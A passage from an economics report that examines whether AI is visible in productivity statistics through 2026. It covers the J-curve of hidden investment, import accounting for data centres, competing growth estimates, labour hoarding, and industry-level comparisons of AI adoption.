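These estimates depend heavily on the assumed $10 of market value per dollar of computer capital. At $5, the hidden part would be $4 instead of $9, and the correction would be less than half as large. A firm's market value may also exceed the cost of its assets because investors expect monopoly profits or are too optimistic. The method assumes competitive markets and sensible investors, so it would count the excess value from either source as hidden capital.

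The correction also had an awkward result. Uncounted investment might have explained the slowdown after 2004, but counting it made the slowdown worse.

| Period | Official TFP growth per year | Adjusted TFP growth per year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% | 0.57 points |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% | 0.31 points |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.49 points | |

The adjustment raises growth in both periods, but more in the boom because software investment was growing especially fast then. Hidden investment could account for the whole slowdown only if the official figures for 2005–2017 missed 1.80 percentage points of growth a year, nearly six times the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on a constant ratio of hidden to measured investment. If each dollar of software needed more reorganization after 2004 than before, more of the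 slowdown would be due to mismeasurement.

The J-curve can therefore be real and large without explaining a particular period of weak growth. In this case, the statistics omitted trillions of dollars of output, but the omissions were spread across years of both strong and weak growth.

### What the accounts already count in the AI boom

GDP already includes most of the visible spending on AI. Data centres, the computers inside them and purchased software count as investment when firms build or buy them. Research and software that a company writes for its own use also count as investment. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software at 9.6 percent.

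This spending still adds little to measured US output, because much of the equipment is imported. When an American company imports a chip for $30,000, investment rises by $30,000, but the accounts then subtract $30,000 of imports because the chip was made abroad. The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that computer and software investment added roughly as much to GDP growth in the third quarter as imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors subtracted. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found a similar pattern for the first three quarters of 2025.

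The accounts are designed to treat chips as capital, like the excavator in the trench-digging example. A data-centre boom can therefore coincide with ordinary TFP growth even without a J-curve.

The accounts also record what data centres sell. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that services from the new data centres could soon contribute about as much to GDP as the investment has so far. But a business that pays for AI services usually records them as a running cost. If its own output stays the same, its contribution to GDP falls by the amount it paid, which cancels the AI provider's gain.

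When employees spend paid hours learning to use AI, or managers redesign jobs around it, the accounts record the wages and hours but mostly don't count the work as investment. The same is true of fees for consultants who advise on the reorganization. Hidden output from AI should therefore be mainly in the firms that use AI, and much less in those that build data centres.

There is reason to doubt that companies using AI are building much hidden capital yet. Most US firms either don't use AI or don't use it very intensively, according to Carollo and colleagues. Gao also describes a survey by the risk consultancy Marsh of more than 4,500 people who manage staff or risk in 26 markets, in which 40% named investment in AI without matching investment in training among their greatest concerns. Marsh concludes that most companies treat AI as an add-on to existing jobs and processes. Companies that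 skip the training and redesign aren't building hidden capital, so the implementation lag better explains their weak productivity.

### How much AI-related output could be hidden now

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a rough calculation for AI in 2017. US economic growth had averaged 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17 percent from 2010 to 2017. The gap of 0.55 points came to $107 billion of output in a $19.5 trillion economy. Measured corporate investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment would have had to be $2.70 to $4.10 per measured dollar to account for the gap. They considered this plausible because the estimated ratios for computers were higher.

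That calculation applies to only one year. If firms made $107 billion of hidden investment every year, measured growth would fall in the first year and then return to normal, because η would have stopped rising. To take 0.55 points off growth in each of the eight years from 2010 to 2017, hidden investment would have had to rise by about $107 billion every year, to roughly $860 billion, which is more than 20 times the measured investment in AI. The three economists thought AI was unlikely to explain much of the shortfall before 2017.

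The numbers are very different now. Gao reports that the World Economic Forum puts global investment in AI at more than $250 billion in 2025. The table uses that figure and a US economy of $30 trillion, and ignores GDP growth after the first year. Its rows show the gap from the 2017 calculation, the record understatement from the software boom, and the amount that would have to be hidden for true growth to be 6.5 percent today, five percentage points above the 2010s average.

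| Growth hidden each year | Hidden investment needed in year 1 | Per dollar of measured AI investment | Hidden investment needed in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 points | $165 billion | $0.66 | $495 billion |
| 1.25 points | $375 billion | $1.50 | $1.1 trillion |
| 4.4 points | $1.3 trillion | $5.30 | $4.0 trillion |

Hiding half a percentage point of growth for a year now takes 66 cents of unmeasured investment per dollar of AI investment, compared with at least $2.70 in 2017. A J-curve effect of that size is much more plausible now than it was then. The 66-cent figure uses the worldwide total of $250 billion in AI investment. Counting only US investment would raise it, although spending has also grown since 2025, which would lower it.

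It would be a mistake to apply the old ratio of $9 to AI, which would imply more than $2 trillion of hidden investment a year. In the 1990s, the firm that bought the computers usually also reorganized around them. AI chips sit in cloud companies' data centres, and many of the customers they could serve have barely begun to change how they work, so doubling the number of chips doesn't double the amount of retraining.

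Existing spending on training and organization gives a better sense of scale. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, put it at 5 percent of US GDP a year, based on data for 2010 to 2019. If AI raised it to 5.5 percent over three years, measured growth would be about 0.16 points a year too low. A rise to 7.5 percent over the same period would hide about 0.8 points a year. To match the record of 1.25 points a year for three years, firms would have to increase their total spending on training and organization by four fifths, to about 9 percent of GDP.

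Counting working hours leads to a similar conclusion. If an hour spent reorganizing is worth as much as any other hour of work, hiding 1.25 points of growth in one year would require moving half an hour of every worker's 40-hour week from ordinary production to preparing for AI. Hiding the same amount the next year would require moving another half hour on top of the first. Some firms have surely moved at least this much, but it is a lot for the average worker, given that most firms make little use of AI. The comparison would not hold if AI systems did much of the reorganizing themselves.

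A reasonable guess is that uncounted AI-related investment now hides a few tenths of a percentage point of productivity growth a year, though nobody has measured it directly. The amount could be a full point if companies are changing much faster than the surveys suggest, or close to zero if they are mostly buying tools without changing how they work.

Economists who favour the J-curve are similarly uncertain about where AI stands on it. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan consider surging AI investment and ordinary TFP growth consistent with its early phase, but both are also consistent with AI doing very little. In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson writes that it is too early to place AI on the curve with much precision. He adds that with earlier technologies, productivity growth could be understated for well over a decade, so slow measured growth does not show that AI is having no effect.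 People could use the same reasoning to excuse weak figures almost indefinitely, unless they are also expected to show that spending on training and redesign is rising.

### What a record understatement would mean for growth

If the official figures are missing as much growth as they did at the peak of the software boom, true labour productivity growth over the latest four quarters was about 3.4 percent instead of 2.1 percent. That would be well above the rate of the 2010s. The 1.25 points missed at that peak were for TFP growth, but hidden output raises both measures by similar amounts.

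Even if today's statistics understate productivity growth by a record amount, and AI deserves credit for the whole increase since the 2010s, productivity would be growing about as fast as it did when firms adopted personal computers and the internet. A fair comparison corrects both periods for uncounted investment. Measured growth in the earlier boom was 2.8 percent a year, and adding the 0.57-point correction brings it to about 3.4 percent, the same as today's corrected rate.

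AI could break the record, but true growth of 6.5 percent would require breaking it by a wide margin. Hidden output would have to lower measured growth by 4.4 percentage points each year. After three years, about 12 percent of everything the economy produced would be uncounted, on top of whatever was uncounted before. If people did that work, it would take almost five hours of every 40-hour week. Surveys of firms and workers would very likely detect a change of that size.

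We also can't infer much from a J-curve about how large the eventual gains will be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the more transformative a technology is, the more likely statisticians are to underestimate its early effects. That seems right, but a technology can have an early dip without being transformative. The largest J-curve they estimated was for software, and the boom that accompanied it, from 1995 to 2004, was ordinary in size.

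Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan quantify the same point with a model, which assumes that firms can hardly benefit from a new technology until they have built the hidden capital to go with it. In their model, a technology that will eventually allow 1 percent more output from the same inputs first lowers measured TFP by about 0.4 percent. If the dip is proportional to the eventual gain, a dip of 1.25 percent would precede a gain of only about 3 percent, or two to three years of normal TFP growth.

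They also consider what happens if firms prepare for a breakthrough that never arrives. The firms build hidden capital, find they have too much and cut back, and the investment boom turns into a slump. Before firms discover the excess, the boom can look much like the early part of a successful J-curve.

Economists who accept the J-curve disagree about how large the later gains will be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as seeing the potential for "massive" productivity gains. Furman told Feng that some firms are now in the downward part of the curve and that he is optimistic about what comes next. By that he means labour productivity growth rising from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley expect.

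## National productivity figures through 2026

US productivity, measured as output per hour in nonfarm business, rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. That is close to the average rate since 1947, but slower than in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. AI's share of the growth remains small or uncertain.

### The latest US figures

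In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours worked at 0.1 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Hours have hardly grown since early 2024. The table shows estimates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026.

| Four quarters to | Output | Hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
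| Q2 2024 | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Q4 2024 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Q2 2025 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Productivity growth peaked in early 2024. Productivity rose 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, although AI use was spreading quickly. AI could still have contributed more in 2025 than in 2024 if other influences on productivity weakened. But the national figures do not yet show productivity growth rising with AI use.

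### Why economists quote different growth rates

During 2026, economists quoted productivity growth rates from 1.9 to 2.8 percent for the same economy and drew different conclusions about AI. The rates differ mostly because the economists measured different periods and different parts of the economy.

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes his reasoning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase".

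The first official estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth, published five days after Ma's article, was only 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* then used GDP and total hours worked to estimate that productivity grew by 1.9 percent in 2025, slightly below the official 2.1 percent. GDP, which includes government and other sectors where measured productivity hardly changes, grew by 2.2 percent that year, while nonfarm business output grew by 2.5 percent. That difference is enough to explain the lower estimate.

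Brynjolfsson's higher estimate for 2025 is close to the official figure for growth between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, but well above the figure for the year as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the quarter-to-quarter growth at 2.8 percent in March, and now puts it at 2.5 percent. Average productivity in 2025 was 2.1 percent higher than in 2024.

Jason Furman used the March data to calculate productivity growth of 2.8 percent over one year, 2.5 percent a year over two years and 2.2 percent a year over six, according to Imas's regularly updated review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The six-year rate starts from the peak of the last business cycle, which removes much of the distortion from the pandemic. Among comparable periods since 1973, only the dotcom era had faster growth. Furman had doubted that AI was visible in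 the national data, but partly because of studies of individual businesses, he came to agree with Brynjolfsson that it might be contributing.

Furman also found that productivity was 2.2 percent above the level that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had predicted in January 2020. Spread over six years, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year. Annual growth has picked up by 0.7 points from the previous cycle, so the CBO had forecast about half of the pickup before the pandemic and ChatGPT. Crediting AI with the full 0.7 points therefore assumes that the improvement the CBO expected would not have happened without AI.

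| Estimate | Annual growth | Period and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, February 2026 | 2.7% | 2025 |
| The Economist, February 2026 | 1.9% | 2025, from GDP and total hours |
| Furman, March 2026 | 2.8%, 2.5%, 2.2% | One, two and six years to Q4 2025, nonfarm business |
| Syverson, August 2026 | 2.2% | Since mid-2022 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026 | 2.1% | Year to Q3 2026, nonfarm business |

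Measured productivity growth can depend heavily on the starting date. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* shows growth of 2.9 percent over the latest year, 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, and 1.4 percent a year since early 2021. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* reports growth of 2.7 percent a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

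The pandemic explains this spread. When restaurants and hotels closed, many people in jobs with low output per hour stopped working, so the average among those still working rose. It fell again as those businesses reopened. A calculation that starts in early 2021, near the peak, shows almost no pickup, while one that starts at the low point afterward shows a large one. Chad Syverson writes in his Economic Innovation Group essay that the rise and fall was probably a "spurious measurement phenomenon", and he starts his calculation in mid-2022, after it had ended.

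Revisions have also changed the figures from month to month. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 at 1.9 percent, and by August it had raised this to 2.5 percent. The bureau first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 0.8 percent, cut the estimate to 0.3 percent in June (Quartz 2026), and restored it to 0.8 percent in August. Its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025, which impressed economists in March at 2.8 percent, is now 1.6 percent.

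Brynjolfsson himself said that the country would need several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. In the three quarters since the period he wrote about, productivity has grown 2.9, 2.2 and 2.1 percent year over year. That is faster than in the 2010s, but it isn't the further acceleration one would expect from a take-off.

### Whether the timing fits AI

Productivity growth picked up around mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Syverson notes that AI investment was still very small relative to the economy. He also points to a cause that fits the timing better, the rise in Americans changing jobs and starting businesses as the pandemic eased. This can raise productivity by moving workers to firms that make better use of them. Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, likewise says in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*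 (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains so far came before AI.

AI therefore probably did not start the acceleration, but it could be helping to sustain it. By 2025, AI investment was clearly visible in national statistics, and businesses were adopting the technology faster. Syverson argues that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. That is reasonable if the earlier causes are fading. A burst of job changes and new businesses should eventually end, so several more years of growth above 2 percent would need another explanation.

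The Economist roughly calculated that AI could have added about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025. Generative AI's share of US working hours rose by 1.6 points, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025. A review of studies in real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. The calculation multiplies the increase in hours share by those gains.

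The Economist considers even this estimate too generous because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. The estimate also assumes that every hour of AI use brings the same gains as in the workplaces researchers chose to study. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would add only 0.01 points to TFP growth in 2025, according to Imas. Most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3 points a year over the next decade, according to BMO, a Canadian bank.

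National totals can't show whether AI contributed as much as the top of The Economist's range, which would be most of the 0.7-point pickup, or as little as the lowest of the other estimates, which would be too small to detect.

### Slower growth in hours

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thinks the pickup comes mostly from a change in the labour market. In CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he compares the years since 2022 with 2013 to 2019. US productivity growth rose from about 1.3 to 2.4 percent a year. Growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 points as firms added far fewer hours, while output growth barely changed.

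Luck's explanation is that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. Suppose a hotel keeps 105 employees when it has enough work for 100. If five leave and the hotel doesn't replace them, output per hour rises by 5 percent without any new technology. The hotel can't repeat this gain because it has no surplus staff left.

The national figures for 2022 fit this account quite well. The surge in hours worked that year left productivity about 3 percent below its previous trend. If firms made up that shortfall over the next three years by hiring less, productivity growth would be about one percentage point a year higher than usual, which is close to the acceleration Luck measures.

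Luck also thinks today looks more like 2009 than the late 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, US output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose mainly because firms cut hours faster than output. He rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer because hours were still rising between 1987 and 1995 and are now falling.

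This comparison is less convincing than the evidence on hoarded workers. Official hours are flat rather than falling, and rose by 0.4 percent in 2025. The workforce was also growing much faster in the 1990s. If hours stayed flat today and a new technology raised productivity by 2.8 percent a year, as in the computer boom, output would also grow by 2.8 percent. Under Luck's test, that would count as an ordinary economy with weak hiring. Output growth can't show whether firms need fewer workers because of technology or because they have surplus staff.

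Labor hoarding also does not easily explain the gain since 2019. If firms take on surplus workers and later lose them, productivity should return to its old path, not rise above it. The table shows estimates of where productivity stood relative to that path, based on growth rates from The Productivity Institute and Syverson.

| Date | Output per hour (Q4 2019 = 100) | Level at the 2007–19 pace | Gap |
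|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2021 | 106 | 102 | 4% |
| Mid-2022 | 105 | 104 | 1% |
| Q1 2026 | 114 | 110 | 4% |

Productivity is about 4 percent higher than if it had kept growing at its old pace, so something other than labor hoarding and its reversal probably raised it. But it was also about 4 percent above that path in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. If part of that early gain was real, perhaps from remote work and online sales, excess hiring could have hidden it in 2022 until the hiring was reversed. AI would then have had little to do with the pickup. If the early gain only reflected a change in who was working, the economy has gained about 3 percent since mid-2022, and AI could explain more of the pickup. Syverson's view of the pandemic bump favours the second interpretation, but we can't tell from the totals which is right.

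Changes in who works may also be inflating the latest figures. The Economist points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from jobs with low output per hour in farming and construction, and that temporary employment has fallen sharply. If 1 percent of workers leave, and they were half as productive as the average worker, output per hour rises by about 0.5 percent even though nobody has become more productive. But the headline series excludes farming, so the loss of farm workers cannot affect it.

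Optimists interpret the same flat hours differently. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, sees an "emerging structural shift" in the growing gap between output and hours, and lists early effects of AI among the possible causes. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, accepts that overhiring probably explains the first job cuts at technology companies. But Ma reports that Brown credits AI with a large contribution because those companies kept cutting jobs even as their output boomed. This is a fair objection to the idea that all the cuts reflect hoarding, although Luck found in tests across industries that hoarding, not AI use, predicted the slowdown in hours.

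Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may be limiting productivity growth. That would make sense if people are staying in jobs where they produce less than they could elsewhere. Syverson attributes part of the productivity pickup to the opposite, a burst of job changes.

The cause of the acceleration matters for the federal budget. In February 2026 the CBO added to its forecast an assumption that AI would raise productivity. According to CSIS, each 0.1-percentage-point change in productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. If the labour-driven part of the acceleration disappeared, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned.

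### Data centres and output per hour

Both building AI data centres and using AI can affect productivity figures. Because the national accounts subtract imports, a $1 billion US data centre with $600 million of imported chips and equipment adds only $400 million to GDP, for the construction, electrical work and equipment supplied domestically.

The investment boom can look much more important to GDP growth before imports are subtracted than after. The Economist cites Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment produced roughly 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That estimate does not subtract imports, and Menzie Chinn's calculation for the third quarter of 2026 showed that imports of computers and chips can cancel most of the increase in spending.

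The first half of 2025 was also unusual. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) describes large swings in imports and inventories that year. Nonfarm output shrank at an annual rate of 0.9 percent in the first quarter and grew at 5.2 percent in the second, while productivity growth rose from −0.9 to 4.2 percent. Neither productivity figure is a sensible measure of how useful AI had become by then.

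Some investors think data-centre construction itself explains much of the productivity pickup. GSFM, a fund manager, argues in *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) that AI investment adds to output while needing little labour. Imported chips do need little US labour, but they also add nothing to US output. The domestic part of the investment raises average productivity only if it takes fewer hours per dollar than other business output, and much of it is construction, which takes many hours. Even if an extra $100 billion of domestic output took no additional labour, it would raise output per hour in nonfarm business by only about 0.4 percent, and only in the year it first appeared.

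Once built, a data centre becomes part of the nation's capital and can raise output per hour for as long as people use it. BMO expects the six largest US cloud companies to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. But capital per hour can also rise because hours are growing slowly, and Luck finds that growth in capital input has slowed since the 2010s. For example, if capital growth slowed from 3 to 2.5 percent a year and hours growth slowed from 1.7 to 0.4 percent, growth in capital per hour would still rise from 1.3 to 2.1 percent, adding about 0.3 points to labour productivity growth.

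Gains from more capital still make people richer if the output is worth more than the equipment costs, but they do not raise TFP.

### Total factor productivity

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's measure of utilization-adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, according to Luck, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent. By the TFP measure, the efficiency of the US economy barely changed in a year when AI models were improving quickly.

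This only partly supports Luck's view that the boom is cyclical, though he treats it as independent support. The gap of about 2.4 points between the two growth rates includes changes in capital per hour and skills, as well as in how hard firms work their resources. Capital per hour and skills could keep improving for years, so some of the gain could last even if technology contributed nothing.

The 0.07 percent figure is also suspiciously low. Official TFP growth averaged 0.4 percent a year even in the slump from 2005 to 2017. If the new figure were right, all technical progress in the US economy, from AI and everything else, would have almost stopped. Economists have to infer effort from other data, so errors in a single year can easily be larger than the growth they are trying to measure. Syverson says that the longer-run pattern he finds in labour productivity also holds for TFP, which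 suggests that efficiency has improved since mid-2022 even if the latest year was poor.

Optimists also point to the mid-1990s, when heavy investment and weak TFP growth came shortly before the computer boom, although an investment boom that disappoints can begin the same way. They also argue that the statistics leave out the work of reorganizing around AI. Counting a plausible amount of that work today would add a few tenths of a point to TFP growth. Adding the largest understatement from the software boom would raise TFP growth to about 1.3 percent, still below the official 1.6 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Hidden investment could therefore turn a very bad year into a decent one, but not close to a transformative one.

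### The euro area and the United Kingdom

Europe is a useful comparison because its companies can buy access to most of the same AI models as American companies. In the five years after 2019, output per hour grew much more slowly in the euro area and the United Kingdom than in the United States. If good models were enough to raise national productivity quickly, growth should eventually pick up in all three economies. A pickup only in the United States would suggest a cause specific to that country.

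About 70 percent of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia use AI, according to a survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues that Imas summarizes. Imas also describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in it that adopting AI raised a firm's labour productivity by 4 percent on average. They compared the firms with similar American ones to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms to adopt it.

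Gains of that size could easily go unnoticed in national figures. If firms producing a third of Europe's output each became 4 percent more productive, total output per hour would rise by about 1.3 percent. Spread over five years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, and the rise in European energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine could have outweighed it. Weak European productivity is therefore poor evidence that AI does not help the firms that use it.

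AI could still be contributing to a productivity pickup that occurs only in the United States. American productivity also pulled ahead of Europe's after 1995, although European firms could buy the same computers, and American firms may again be quicker to reorganize around a new technology. But a US-only pickup would be evidence against the idea that AI is so easy to use that the old barriers no longer matter. A similar acceleration in Europe, without America's data-centre boom or its recent changes in hiring and immigration, would be much better evidence that AI is raising productivity than another strong year in the United States.

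## Comparing industries that use more AI with those that use less

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. To test this, economists calculate how much each industry's growth has changed since AI spread, then check whether the change is larger where AI use is higher. They use the change rather than current growth alone because software and information businesses were growing quickly long before ChatGPT.

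Suppose productivity growth rises from 1 to 2.5 percent a year in law firms, which use AI heavily, and from 1 to 1.5 percent in hotels, which don't. Comparing the two removes the effect of anything that raised growth by half a point in both, such as a stronger economy, and AI may explain the remaining point. But if AI itself raised growth by half a point in both industries, the comparison would remove that gain too. And if something else helped law firms more than hotels, we would mistake its effect for AI's.

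### Syverson's sectors and the problem of retail

In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Chad Syverson calculates each sector's contribution to national productivity growth in 2007–19 and 2019–25, multiplying the sector's own productivity growth by its share of working hours. A sector with a tenth of all hours and 3 percent growth contributes 0.3 percentage points. He then compares the change in each sector's contribution between the two periods with the share of its firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, weighted by employment. Information, finance and professional services use AI most, and mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it least.

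Productivity accelerated more in sectors that use more AI, but the link is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail weakens the link most, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few of its firms use AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be chance, but Syverson says that leaving retail out means treading on "thin statistical ice".

He is right to be wary, because removing the worst-fitting point from a small set strengthens the link even if AI had no effect. The usual significance test is valid only if the researcher chose the sectors before seeing the results. A fairer check would also remove the sector that strengthens the link most.

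There is some case for treating retail separately, because its gains have sources other than AI. It made the second-largest contribution to US TFP growth from 1997 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's industry accounts (BEA 2026). But Syverson has already subtracted retail's earlier growth, and every other sector also has its own history. Retail also shows how much a sector can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, which we need to know before crediting AI with an acceleration elsewhere.

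### Luck's test of AI against surplus workers

Philip Luck's CSIS analysis uses six measures of AI exposure, which estimate how much of an industry's work AI could do or is already doing. One is based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicts which industries' growth in hours worked slowed after 2022, or which industries had faster productivity growth through 2024.

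Luck's measure of surplus workers does predict the slowdown in hours. Industries that had kept more staff than they needed through 2021 cut back most afterward, and this remains true when he adds each AI measure to the regression.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause most of the slowdown in hours, but weaker evidence about productivity, because the successful prediction was about hours. Measurement error could also explain some of that success. If the surplus and the later cuts are calculated from the same hours data, overestimating an industry's hours in 2021 would make it look overstaffed that year and make its hours appear to fall afterward. The six failed predictions are also not independent, because measures of AI exposure tend to rank industries similarly.

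Luck accepts that AI may be helping individual firms, but says his results rule out effects large enough to show up across whole industries by 2024. The results support that claim only if his test could have detected effects of that size.

### Studies that find a link

Several other studies do find that industries with more AI grew faster. Most of the links are too large for AI to explain alone.

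Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed found that an industry with 10 percentage points more firms using AI had productivity growth about 2 points a year higher between late 2023 and mid-2025. If those extra firms produced a tenth of the industry's output, their productivity would have to grow 20 points a year faster than the rest to explain the difference. AI adoption was probably also higher in industries that were growing quickly anyway. Çakır Melek and Miller also measured how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s, which is closer to Syverson's method. AI adoption explained only 3 percent of the variation in those changes. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturing used less AI.

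*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the quarter of sectors that used AI most in 2022 with the rest. After 2021, labour productivity growth in the high-use sectors rose by 1.3 percentage points a year relative to the others, but the averages behind that figure are less encouraging about AI's effect.

| Labour productivity growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 |
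|---|---|---|
| Industries with the most AI use | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Growth hardly rose in the industries that use more AI, and nearly the whole difference comes from growth stalling in the others. A likely reason for the stall is that restaurants, hotels and similar businesses were hiring again after the pandemic. The result for total factor productivity (TFP) is stronger evidence for an effect of AI, because TFP growth rose from 0.7 to 2.0 percent a year in the industries that use more AI and fell in the others. But only about 5 percent of firms used AI in 2022, even counting those that were just testing it, and ChatGPT came out a month before the year ended.

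Highfill and Samuels also ranked sectors by their AI use in 2018, which replaced private education with finance in the top group. Both estimates fell by more than half and were no longer statistically significant, so the results depend on one or two sectors, as they did with retail.

With another year of data, the BEA found that nine of 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth than the whole economy from 2021 to 2024. It does not claim that AI was the cause. Some of these industries had been ahead for decades, and the information sector contributed 0.11 percentage points a year to national TFP growth, compared with 0.12 before 2021. One of the 11 is real estate, where the agency suspects that inconsistent data on owner-occupied housing distort the figures.

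The strongest evidence that AI raises productivity comes from combining data from several countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that US industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher gained an extra 2.9 percent in productivity from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, relative to their pre-pandemic trend. Alexander Bick and four colleagues at the bank also compared industries across 29 European countries. Productivity in the industries that use more AI today grew no faster than in others from 2015 to 2019, but did grow faster from 2022 to 2024. This makes it less likely that the recent difference merely continues an earlier one.

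This effect also looks too big. In the same economists' survey, Americans who use AI said it saves them about 6 percent of their working hours. If another 10 percent of an industry's workers saved that much, its productivity would rise by about 0.6 percent, a fifth of the estimated 2.9 percent. Firms could also gain from automated systems that workers don't think of as AI, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The European estimate also falls by more than half when the economists remove the most extreme observations. They say that none of these estimates is causal.

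Davis of the Dallas Fed also finds, in *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, that the US industries most exposed to AI grew faster, and that the pattern across countries appears related to high AI use. Comparing countries helps separate AI from other causes. If law and software had sped up everywhere, including in countries where few people use AI, something else about those industries would better explain the growth.

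The results also depend on how economists measure AI use. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* (Makridis, Highfill and Samuels) found that industries within a state had stronger output growth after 2020 if more of their workers reported frequent AI use. It found no such relationship using the Census Bureau's survey measure, which varies only by industry. Until November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), that survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so it missed firms that used AI only for other work, such as accounting or recruitment. But the paper measured AI use in 2025 and 2026 and output only through 2024. Industries that were already doing well may have had more money to spend on AI.

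| Study | Latest growth data | Measure of AI | Link with faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highfill and Samuels | 2023 | Sectors with most firms using AI | Positive, but not with the 2018 ranking |
| Luck, CSIS | 2024 | Six exposure measures | None |
| Kansas City Fed | Mid-2025 | Share of firms using AI | Positive for growth, very weak for changes in contributions |
| St. Louis Fed | Late 2025 | Share of workers using AI | Positive |
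| Syverson, Economic Innovation Group | 2025 | Share of firms using AI | Positive, but could be chance |

Some of the positive links may also come from companies that sell AI rather than those that use it. The Kansas City Fed finds that recent gains in the information sector came from data processing, hosting and publishing, which includes software, and that computer systems design was important within professional services. Highfill and Samuels do not try to separate industries that make AI from those that use it, and note that the distinction was important for computers. The industries that made information technology were the main source of US TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s. A boom among AI companies would be real growth, but it wouldn't show that AI is making law firms or banks much more productive.

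### How large an effect would have to be to show

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that exists. It can be very low when the test compares fewer than 20 sectors.

Take 18 sectors of equal size, nine that use AI heavily and nine that don't. Suppose each sector's annual productivity growth varies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over several years removes some of this noise. If the comparison is between 12 earlier years and six later ones, as in Syverson's, the noise in each sector's change in growth is

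√(3²/12 + 3²/6) = 1.5 points

and the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

1.5 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.7 points

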